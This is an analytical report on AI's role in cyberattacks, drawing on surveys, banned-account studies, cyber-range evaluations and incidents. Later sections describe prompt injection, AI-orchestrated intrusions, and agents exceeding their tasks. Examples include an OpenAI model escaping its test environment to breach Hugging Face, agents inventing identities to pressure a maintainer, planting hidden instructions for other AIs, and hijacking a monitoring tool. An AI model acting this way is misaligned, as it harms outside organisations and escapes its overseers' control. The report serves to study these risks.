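CBS's headline also reported a share of victims as a share of attacks, as Semperis does on its own website. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 69% of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If, among 100 such organisations, 69 suffered three attacks each and 31 suffered one, there would be 238 attacks. If 84 of those organisations noticed AI in one attack each, AI would have featured in 35% of the attacks.

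Censuswide surveyed only people whose organisations had been disrupted by ransomware. THE Journal notes that this was a change from earlier years, so the 2026 figures can't show a trend. Semperis also reports that attackers physically intruded at 19% of the victims, which is surprisingly high because ransomware gangs usually work remotely. Either the sample is unusual or respondents interpreted some questions loosely.

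Proofpoint (2026) surveyed 953 security professionals in March and April. Among those whose organisations had suffered ransomware, 28% said AI had made the attack significantly more effective and 37% said somewhat more effective, which together make up the 65% in the company's headline. Only 9% reported no evidence of AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) quotes the survey report's conclusion that AI involvement was "the norm, not the exception".

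But victims may not be able to tell whether an attacker used AI. In the same survey, 40% said employees hadn't suspected anything because the attack looked authentic. Language models write convincing emails, but so do competent fraudsters, and a victim who has read a lot about AI may take good grammar as proof of it. Suppose AI helped in 30 of 100 attacks. If victims recognise it in 80% of those and wrongly blame it in 60% of the rest, they will report AI in 24 + 42 = 66 attacks. Nobody has measured these error rates, so a survey result of 65% is compatible with a true figure less than half as large. The true figure could also be higher than 65%, because some victims must overlook AI.

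### Counting attackers instead of attacks

The security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% in 2025, according to *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026). The article describes this as a near-doubling of AI-enabled attacks, but the figure may include attacks in which these groups didn't use AI.

Much of the growth could come from counting every attack by a group known to use AI, whether or not the attack itself used it. If 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year and analysts know that nine of them use AI, they count 90 attacks by AI-enabled adversaries. If they know of 17 the next year, they count 170, a rise of 89%, even if no group has changed its behavior. A percentage rise without a starting number also doesn't show whether such attacks make up 2% of the total or 50%.

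CrowdStrike reports specific cases of AI use. A Russian criminal group used AI tools to make the emails in its ClickFix campaigns more credible to Ukrainian speakers. Fancy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, built malware called LameHug that used a language model to help find and collect documents. CrowdStrike judged that LameHug worked no better than traditional malware.

The same way of counting produced a notorious figure in April 2025, when *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Sloan working paper, put the share of AI-driven ransomware attacks at 80%. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cyber-security company. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), the exact claim was that groups that used AI carried out 80.83% of recorded ransomware events. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many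 of these groups, objected that the paper labelled almost every major gang an AI user without evidence, including Emotet, which he said had not existed for years.

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and said an update was in progress. Siegel defended the paper by saying its main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing and that somebody should find a way to measure it, neither of which many people would dispute.

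### What investigators find

Investigators, who have evidence that survey respondents usually lack, give much lower estimates. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of the successful intrusions that Mandiant saw to human and systemic failures. The Mandiant report still describes attackers using AI, mostly to research targets, deceive people and develop malware. In one case, a doctored software package installed malware that checked the victim's computer for AI command-line tools. If it found any, it used them to help with the theft by giving them a prewritten instruction to look for configuration files.

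Sophos (2026) reached a similar view from its casework and from monitoring more than 625,000 customer organisations. It found attackers moving faster through familiar steps, and described the evidence for entirely new types of attack as "limited rather than absent". But Sophos goes further than Mandiant did for 2025 on AI-assisted deception, which it says has moved from experiment to routine operation. The security company Securin studied ransomware in 2025 and found that AI was critical to carrying out only a small number of campaigns, according to Digital IT News' *Securin 2025 Ransomware Report*.

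Set side by side, the answers mostly follow the strictness of the question:

| Source | Whose cases | What counts | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semperis | 1,200 ransomware victims | Attacker used AI, or exploited the victim's AI | 84% |
| Siegel and colleagues, withdrawn | Recorded ransomware events | The gang behind the attack uses AI | 80.83% |
| Proofpoint | Ransomware victims in a survey of 953 people | AI made the attack more effective | 65% |
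| CrowdStrike, in Palmer | Attacks that CrowdStrike tracked | The attacker uses AI | Up 89% in 2025 |
| Securin, in Digital IT News | Ransomware campaigns in 2025 | AI was critical to carrying out the attack | A small number |
| Kutscher | Mandiant's investigations in 2025 | The breach was the direct result of AI | Not typical of 2025 |

A gang that uses a chatbot to edit its emails and then breaks in with a stolen password would count as AI-enabled in the top half of the table but would not be counted in the bottom two rows.

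### The accounts that Anthropic banned

The most detailed evidence comes from the attackers' side. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized what each user had done, and the researchers matched these summaries to ATT&CK, recording 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

Most of the work was preparation. Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, 65% used it to disguise code or files, and 55% used it to disable or weaken a victim's defences. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement between machines. The median account holder used Claude for 16 techniques, a range that Guru and colleagues think might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago. It no longer does, because the least skilled people in the group used about 16 techniques on average and the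 most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

Verizon published an earlier version in its annual report, covering eleven months and 793 accounts. The median was 15 techniques per account, and TechTarget notes that some attackers used 40 or 50. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, so AI was mostly substituting for labour on work that attackers already knew how to do. Verizon's researchers added that "this assessment might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". The longer version may be out of date too, because it stops in March 2026, just before Mythos.

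Malware may be prominent partly because of the tool involved. About 80% of the account holders misused Claude Code, a coding tool, so programming would be expected to dominate. A similar study of a voice-cloning company would presumably find more telephone fraud. The 67% figure therefore reflects what criminals wanted from Claude and is only a rough guide to what they want from AI in general.

### How the risk score works

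Guru and colleagues also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which combines the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact.

Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any factor makes the result zero, but this score adds them. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself while playing with a coding agent. With invented scores of 0 for the person's threat profile, 30 for the model's contribution and 25 for potential impact, multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 55. Adding makes sense because Anthropic wants to notice this case. But the result measures how worrying an account is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Someone who wrote dangerous malware and never used it could score well above someone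 who robbed a small company with a simple script.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Over the same period, account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system) became 8.9% more frequent, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that people, including those with little skill, are increasingly using AI inside networks they have already entered.

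Better detection may explain part of the rise in riskier users' share of the people Anthropic catches misusing Claude. Suppose 400 low-risk and 400 riskier people misuse Claude in each half-year. If Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk group and 100 of the riskier group in the first half, the riskier share is 33%. If it catches 200 and 256 in the second half, the share rises to 56%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed. But that would require Anthropic's detection rate for riskier users to jump from 25% to 64% in six months, with no improvement for low-risk users. That seems like a lot, so some of the rise is probably real.

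Claude also improved during the year, and because the score includes the model's contribution, the same request could earn more points if Claude answered it better. That would be a real increase in danger, but not a change in who was attacking. The scoring also gives the most weight to activities such as lateral movement, so it is unsurprising that lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk account. The 54 people who used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for everyone. Guru and colleagues checked one possible source of circularity by removing technical skill from the score, which hardly changed the ranking, but that check doesn't address the weights on the activities.

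A rising share of risky accounts does not establish their conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because the share could have risen even if Anthropic had banned half as many people in the second half-year.

### Why nobody can calculate the percentage

Calculating the share of attacks that use AI requires knowing how many attacks there were and which of them involved AI. Anthropic knows a good deal about a selected group of users, but most of its records can't be matched to a particular break-in. Many of the banned users may never have broken into anything, while others may have used the same malware against dozens of companies.

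The selection of cases could distort the results in both directions. The study needed detailed accounts, so it was less likely to include somebody who asked for help with one phishing email, and its median of 16 techniques is probably too high for AI-using attackers in general. But Anthropic may never notice a careful attacker who splits the work into innocent-looking requests. Attackers can also run freely available models on their own computers, where no company keeps records.

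Victims know they were attacked, but most traces of AI stay on the attacker's side. Malware written by a model runs like any other malware, and nothing on the victim's network will show whether the attackers used AI to search the stolen files or translate their ransom demands. Investigators have a better chance of detecting AI use when malware contacts an AI service during the attack, as LameHug did.

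The banned accounts give a rough sense of how much an investigator could miss. Suppose AI helped with 60 of 100 break-ins, and 6.5% of the attackers who used it did so to move around inside the network, the same share as among those accounts. Investigators who recognised all of those cases, and no others, would find AI in about four of the 100 break-ins. Low counts from casework are therefore a minimum, even when the investigators are excellent.

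The evidence suggests that AI helped with some part of a large share of attacks in 2026, quite possibly most of them, but that few of those attacks depended on it. The claim that few depended on AI is better supported, because Mandiant, Sophos and Securin all looked for attacks that AI had made possible and found few. The claim that AI helped in a large share relies on how easy AI is to get and how useful criminals seem to find it, and the 84% and 65% figures add little support.

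### What criminals tell one another

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying underground forums, where people discuss tools without a victim or an AI company relaying the information. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) is based on forum posts from January to July 2025. The researchers searched them with a commercial monitoring service and found 12,707 discussion threads. After discarding threads on topics such as pornography and cryptocurrency trading, they closely read the remaining 163 conversations, which came from 21 forums and had 1,661 participants.

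The most common theme was the misuse of ordinary commercial AI. In 61 conversations about legal products, ChatGPT came up in 32, DeepSeek in 17 and Claude in 12. Participants liked DeepSeek because they thought it had fewer restrictions and because they could run it privately, but several complained that models on a home computer were far weaker than commercial ones. They often described Claude as harder to trick into breaking its rules. If that reputation affects which model people use, the accounts Anthropic has banned are not a representative sample of criminals, and perhaps come from those who value good code enough to put up with refusals.

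There was also a market for AI tools made for criminals, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. The researchers counted 27 of these products, but only six came up more than twice. Experienced participants dismissed many of them as scams, or as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safety rules) and a higher price. Hughes and colleagues similarly found in their own forum research that criminals mostly try mainstream AI and rarely adopt custom-made "dark" versions successfully.

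Worries about AI made up 17.6% of the discussion. Some participants said that AI wrote unreliable code and that good malware still needed an expert. Others complained about AI-written posts filling the forums, or warned that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police. A few seemed worried about their jobs. Yet in March 2025, members of Exploit.in, an elite Russian-language forum, asked for a section on AI. One wrote, "We are lagging behind, comrades", and the administrators agreed to create it.

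Dupont and colleagues conclude that criminal AI use in early 2025 was at the stage of "experimental curiosity", confined to a small core of innovators. They cite AI's small share of the conversation, and the 2,264 messages they analysed are only a third of 1% of the 692,333 posts in their pool. But the share is that low partly because of what they chose to exclude, and 12,707 threads is still a lot of discussion. Forum posts are also imperfect evidence of what criminals do, because some participants are undercover analysts and anyone with a profitable method has good reason to keep quiet about it.

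The larger problem with the forum study is that its conversations end in July 2025, before the models that made the most difference to hacking came out. Sophos now describes the underground economy as absorbing AI "as infrastructure" and calls 2026 the inflection point. The study and Sophos could both be right for their dates, in which case criminals went from trying AI out to relying on it within about a year. But Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and no one has repeated the forum study on 2026 data.

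### Where AI's contribution is clearest

A single percentage would hide large differences between types of attack. The evidence of AI use is strongest for phishing and deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people). These attacks increased in 2024 and 2025, language models can clearly do the work, and several companies have caught attackers using them for it. AI very likely contributed to the increase. The forum conversations are consistent with this, since participants had more promising ideas for fraud and deception than for technical attacks.

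Theft of data and passwords also rose, but AI's part in that looks small. Ransomware gangs had other reasons to steal more, mainly the success of extorting victims over stolen files, and they could already copy databases without AI. Some individual criminals probably couldn't have carried out their thefts without AI, but they are too few to explain the overall rise.

Writing malware and exploits falls somewhere between the two. The banned accounts show that attackers used AI for it, but through 2025 other causes probably mattered more, and it was uncertain whether AI had let many attackers do things beyond their own skill. That last judgement is now the most outdated, since Google linked a criminal zero-day exploit to AI in 2026 and some models can now write exploits on their own.

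## What does AI change in an intrusion, and what does it add?

Victims and investigators often can't tell whether AI did any of the work in a break-in. Researchers know when AI did the work in an experiment because they assigned it. Companies, governments and universities ran many such experiments in 2026, and a handful of well-documented attacks allow some comparison with real life. But the experiments measure what AI can do for a well-funded team, which may be more than most criminals get out of it.

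### Finding flaws

*The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) describes NOVA, a system Unit 42 built to look for unknown flaws in open-source software. AI agents read a project's code and history and list places where outside input might reach a dangerous operation, such as opening a file. Other agents try to build a working demonstration of each suspected flaw. The system replays each demonstration in a clean copy of the software and confirms the flaw only if the replay works. People become involved at the final review.

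In two months, NOVA examined 3,915 projects and confirmed 14,090 flaws. Zou's team found only 85 of them in public records, so 99.4% were new. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs odd input until they crash, helped find and fix about 10,000 flaws in 1,000 projects from 2016 to August 2023.

NOVA also found different kinds of flaws. Only 8% of its findings were memory errors and similar faults, which automated crash-testing is good at finding. Much of the rest were mistakes in logic, such as a program not checking whether a user may open a file. These mistakes don't cause crashes, so finding them requires understanding what the program is supposed to do. People could always find them this way, but slowly.

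The headline count of 14,090 flaws needs some qualification. The 3,833 Go and JavaScript projects, mostly small packages, averaged 1.6 flaws each, while the other 82 projects averaged about 97 and accounted for more than half the total. Zou also counts 4,141 "downstream exposures", where an application can reach a flaw in a component it uses. If the 14,090 includes these, the number of separate flaws is nearer 10,000. Zou rates 40% of the flaws high or critical, but that share falls to 29% on the previous version of the same severity scale. These caveats don't change the picture much, because even 10,000 flaws in two months is a lot.

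In a side test on 14 projects, the most productive model found 235 flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that all the others missed. So a company that scans its code with the best model and fixes every flaw it finds will still leave flaws that an attacker could find with a weaker model.

Software flaws take longer to fix than to find. The security company Trail of Bits has reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466, and another 213 have proposed fixes that are not yet merged. The remaining two-thirds have no merged or proposed fix, though some of those reports will have turned out to be wrong. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that several Australian government websites went offline in October for urgent patching after researchers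 abroad used AI to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the web.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the newest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview on their own software. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a company that searches far more will find more flaws even with an older model.

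The best test of this comes from curl, a program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its makers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could. But curl may have had few flaws left, in which case the test can't separate good models from very good ones.

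Epoch AI does see a gain from fewer false alarms, which can make checking much cheaper. In the earlier costing of AI-found flaws, a person had to check 1,000 suspected flaws at $100 each to find 100 real ones, for a total of $100,000. If the model had found the same 100 by listing only 125 suspected flaws, checking would have cost $12,500.

### Writing exploits

AI's improvement at writing exploits is easier to see. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into an index and plotted the models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models roughly equal. Epoch AI attributes part of the disagreement to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

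One of these tests, ExploitGym, gives the model descriptions of 898 real flaws in software such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model has to use each flaw to make the program run code that the model chooses. This puts it in the position of an attacker who has just read a security notice, so the clearest measured gain is in exploiting known vulnerabilities. ExploitGym switches off the standard protections that a real attacker would have to get past, but Mythos Preview also made a big jump on ExploitBench, which leaves them on.

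Models released since then have gone further. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their makers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest group.

Models can also find and exploit new flaws without help, which is harder. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts Anthropic's announcement that Mythos had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. There is less evidence so far of criminals using AI this way. In 2026 Google reported a criminal zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first documented case of an "AI-developed" zero-day, a term that suggests AI did all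 the work. We can't tell from one exploit how common such help has become.

### Deceiving people by email and voice

AI-written phishing emails are often said to work more than four times as well as ordinary ones. That figure matches the results of a 2024 experiment in which Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 people in four groups. Among people who got a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails that human experts wrote for each recipient, and also 54% for emails from a system that used AI to research the recipients and write to them. When a person corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

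So the AI's emails did much better than a low-effort fraudster's and about as well as a skilled one's. Each group had only about 25 people, so the test could have missed a real gap of 25 points between the experts and the AI. In a larger IBM test in 2023, on about 1,600 employees of a healthcare company, 14% clicked on the human team's email and 11% on ChatGPT's. But the team took about 16 hours to write its email, while ChatGPT took five minutes.

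Both experiments predate the current models, which presumably write better, but the saving in labour matters more. Someone who spends half an hour researching and writing each email can send 16 a day and, at a 54% click rate, get eight or nine clicks. If a model writes 1,000 such emails in a day, the same rate gives 540 clicks. Real campaigns do far worse because mail filters stop most messages, and a thousand near-perfect emails from one sender would attract attention, but the ratio matters more than the totals. Before language models, a fraudster had to choose between sending a few good emails and many bad ones.

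Voice is harder to judge. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people recordings of real voices and AI clones. Listeners took a clone for the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they knew they were in an experiment and weren't under the pressure of a live call.

Voice cloning also matters less for intrusions than for payment fraud, because it helps when the victim knows the person being imitated. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video meeting with fake versions of senior colleagues. The gangs that rang company help desks, by contrast, posed as employees whom the person answering had probably never met, so any plausible voice would do. An AI that could hold thousands of calls at once in any language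 would change intrusions more, because attackers would no longer need a fluent person on every call.

### Working inside a network

Attackers banned from Claude seldom used it to move between machines, and most of them probably never reached that stage of an intrusion. Tests of what AI could do at that stage use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has a test range called "The Last Ones" that imitates a small company's network. The full attack has 32 steps, from first survey to full takeover, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best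 model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, though with so few attempts the rise could be luck. The later version also took over a second range, which imitates an industrial control system and which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the technology site The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since, on the whole, nearly completed the 32-step attack, and the best freely available models trail the leaders on it by about seven months.

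AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time human experts need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI cannot tell where their limit lies.

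But AISI's ranges have no defenders, so a model faces no consequences for setting off an alarm. The attacker also starts with a foothold. Balassone and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Alias Robotics, filled part of this gap by adding an AI defender. The defender had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings. Then the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to imitate one of five state hacking groups, and the two worked against each other for up to five and a half hours.

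| Test | Attacker | Defender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, company network, April | Mythos Preview | None | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 |
| AISI, company network, later | Mythos Preview, newer version | None | Complete takeover in 6 of 10 |
| AISI, company network, later | GPT-5.5 | None | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 |
| AISI, industrial network, later | Mythos Preview, newer version | None | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 |
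| Balassone and colleagues, company network | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI | 2 to 12 machines taken in each of 10 |
| Balassone and colleagues, military network | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI | Defended or stalemate in all 10 |

The defender made surprisingly little difference to the outcome. The attacker got into every company network and failed on every military one, regardless of which group it imitated or which of two models was defending. In eight of the ten company networks, it also took over the defender's monitoring tool and used it to control other machines, without being told to.

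The layout of the network seems to have decided the outcome. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours to take over a military-style range and four hours to take over a company one. The ten successful defences may have held because the attackers ran out of time, since they had far less than 48 hours. The researchers reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before time was up. That is a fair answer for Opus 4.6, but a stronger model might have found more approaches to try.

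### Running several stages without a person

The best-known case of AI running an attack is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to the company's report at the time, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

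The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm and broke the job into small tasks that looked harmless. According to Guru and colleagues, the group ran Claude Code on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools, so that Claude could run the tools itself instead of advising a person who ran them. Claude surveyed targets, broke in, moved between machines and chose which data to copy.

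The group's 30 techniques covered 13 of ATT&CK's tactics, and none was exotic. They included logging in remotely with an administrator's standard tool, exploiting flaws in network services and compressing stolen files. The new element was how the group connected the steps. In an ordinary operation, a person reads the result of each step and decides on the next, so the attack can go no faster than that person can read.

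Anthropic, the only company that could see the conversations, estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. If that is right, one team could handle five to ten times as many targets as before. Claude also made things up, sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check its results. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let other companies look for the campaign in their own records.

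The attacks succeeded against only a few of the 30 targets, but the models of late 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger evidence of what autonomy makes possible comes from a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The agents got in with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's upload processing. Over a weekend they gained more privileges, collected passwords for its cloud services and spread to several groups of machines. They reached some internal datasets but, as far as the company could tell, didn't tamper with anything that customers download.

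Fortune (2026) puts the total at 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of two or three a minute, day and night. Most of them failed. If each attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining further access, a person who made 200 attempts in that time would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, while an agent that made 17,600 could expect to succeed 17 or 18 times. Real attempts aren't independent, but the principle holds. A patient human team could have made all the same moves but would rarely have bothered, so the agent's speed makes this kind of intrusion feasible in practice.

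SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy as what is new. Once the agents could run code, they relied mostly on exposed credentials, as human intruders do.

### Attacks on AI systems

The stages so far existed before AI. Attacks on AI assistants did not, because there was nothing to attack.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an assistant that reads an email containing a hidden order may carry it out. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It resembles an attack on website databases in which a visitor types a command into a search box and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent that attack by telling the database which part is the command and which is the data. The NCSC warned in December 2025 that language models have no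 such dividing line and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

In June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. A single email could have led Copilot to pass on confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything, so the attacker would not have had to deceive an employee, the step phishing has always relied on. Microsoft fixed the flaw and knew of no affected customers.

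Attackers also exploit the add-ons that let assistants send email or search databases, and here their methods look more familiar. In September 2025 the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, an add-on for sending email, had started to copy every message to its developer. Early in 2026 Koi examined 2,857 add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and judged 341 of them malicious. Most came from one campaign that used this new channel for a trick close to ClickFix, telling users to first install extra software that in fact stole passwords.

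### Malware that queries a model

Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, but a few recent programs use a language model to write part of their code on the victim's machine. Balassone and colleagues cite a Google count of at least five such malware families, some of which use a model to disguise their own code. One advantage for attackers is that newly written code does not match the known samples that antivirus software partly relies on to recognise malware.

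This technique is new, but it has had little practical effect so far, and the count of five overstates its progress. One of the five, PromptLock, was an academic prototype from New York University, and Google judged another, PromptFlux, to be unfinished and unable to break into anything. Russian military hackers did use LameHug, but CrowdStrike considered it no more effective than traditional malware. Malware that depends on a commercial model also has to contact the company that runs the model, which gives that company a chance to cut it off. Malware could carry a small model of its own, but that would make it large and slow on most office computers.

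### Intrusions with no attacker

Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police, but no person had set out to attack the company. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. They had broken out of the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

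In an earlier case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the Australian government. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicines. It tried one technique after another to get the figures and obtained files that were not public. By late September, investigators had found no sign that it had reached personal information. Information Age quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calling the incident "completely unacceptable", though he also described its direct effects as minor.

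OpenAI noticed the breach in August while reviewing its models' misbehaviour, and told the government in September by writing to a general mailbox. It later apologised. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. Hacking laws generally apply to a person who intended to gain access.

The most detailed account is AISI's *Incident Report*, which describes an evaluation that went wrong. In late July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in all, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten runs, agents went outside the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities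 and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Agents also planted hidden instructions where they expected other AI systems to read them. One left messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same problem, and some of those agents found and used what it had left.

AISI had asked only for a solution to the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond that in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Those rates would be a poor guide to everyday use. Some runs had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed, and the runs weren't independent, because later agents used accounts that earlier ones had set up. But AISI also found the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

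Smaller incidents of the same kind happen outside laboratories. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, described an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it (ASD, 2026). This may not amount to an intrusion, though the gym's owner might see it as one.

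These agents entered another organization's systems, unlike an agent that damages its own company's files. To Hugging Face, the event looked exactly like an attack, and everyone treated it as one for five days.

### Substitution or addition, stage by stage

| Stage or type | What AI has changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Scale and speed; logic flaws that older tools missed | Substitution of labour |
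| Writing exploits | Speed, and feasibility for less skilled attackers | Substitution, plus some attacks that nobody would have paid for |
| Deceptive emails | Cost of a good personal message; no gain over an expert | Substitution |
| Deceptive calls | Imitation of a particular person; effect on intrusions unmeasured | Mostly substitution |
| Working inside a network | Complete attacks on poorly defended networks without a person | Substitution |
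| Joining the stages | Far more attempts, fewer people for each target | Substitution, plus extra attacks |
| Hidden instructions to AI assistants | A way in that needs no human mistake | Addition |
| Malicious add-ons for agents | A new place for an old trick | Addition of a target |
| Malware that queries a model | Code that differs on each machine | Addition, so far of little effect |
| Agents with no attacker | A new source of intrusions | Addition |

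In the first six rows, AI does work that people could do, and attackers still get in by conventional methods. The measurements are most reliable for exploits and for work inside networks, where attackers had also used AI least up to March 2026. If attackers now start using AI as fully as the tests show is possible, intrusions through known vulnerabilities and stolen credentials will increase first.

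Hidden instructions are the only item in the table that could plausibly reduce the use of an older method. An intruder who can give orders to an employee's AI assistant doesn't need the employee's password, and if a company lets assistants read every incoming email, outsiders can send them instructions they may follow. For this to displace phishing, most victims would need to have assistants with enough access to be worth hijacking, and the attack would have to work as reliably as a fake login page.

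AI agents that break into systems without an attacker directing them don't compete with criminals. An OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, for example, gives gangs no reason to send fewer phishing emails. These intrusions also barely affect the usual rankings of intrusion methods, because an investigator would record the way into Hugging Face as two flaws in how the company processed uploaded files.

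## How quickly will the mix of attacks change?

Attackers can change their tools much faster than they can change how they break in. During 2025 and 2026, AI took over more of the work of hacking, but most intruders still got in through software flaws, stolen passwords and deception. Forecasting either change requires estimating its rate, which forecasters have long done with a simple model and a few data points.

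### The substitution model

In 1971 John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, studied how new products replace old ones, as margarine had replaced much of the butter that Americans ate. They treated each case as a contest between two ways of meeting the same need. If *f* is the newcomer's share, the model is:

df/dt = k · f · (1 − f)

The constant *k* measures how quickly people switch. With *k* at 0.5 a year, a new method with a 2% share gains about 1 percentage point a year. At 50% it gains 12.5 points a year, and at 98% it gains about 1 point because little is left to replace. The share therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

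The sums are easier with odds, meaning the newcomer's share divided by everyone else's. A 20% share has odds of 0.25, or one new case for every four old ones. In the model, the natural logarithm of the odds rises by *k* every year:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = k · (t − t₀)

Here *t₀* is the date when the newcomer reaches half the total. The log odds of the newcomer's share follow a straight line over time, so two data points are enough to estimate *k*. The takeover time is how long the newcomer takes to go from 10% to 90% of the total. Its odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, and the natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so the takeover time is 4.39/*k*.

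Many past cases fit such curves. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) cites a large body of studies, going back to 1961, that describe one technology replacing another in this way. But those studies mostly concern products and industrial processes, and criminals may not adopt new methods the way consumers and manufacturers do.

### A slow rate and a fast one

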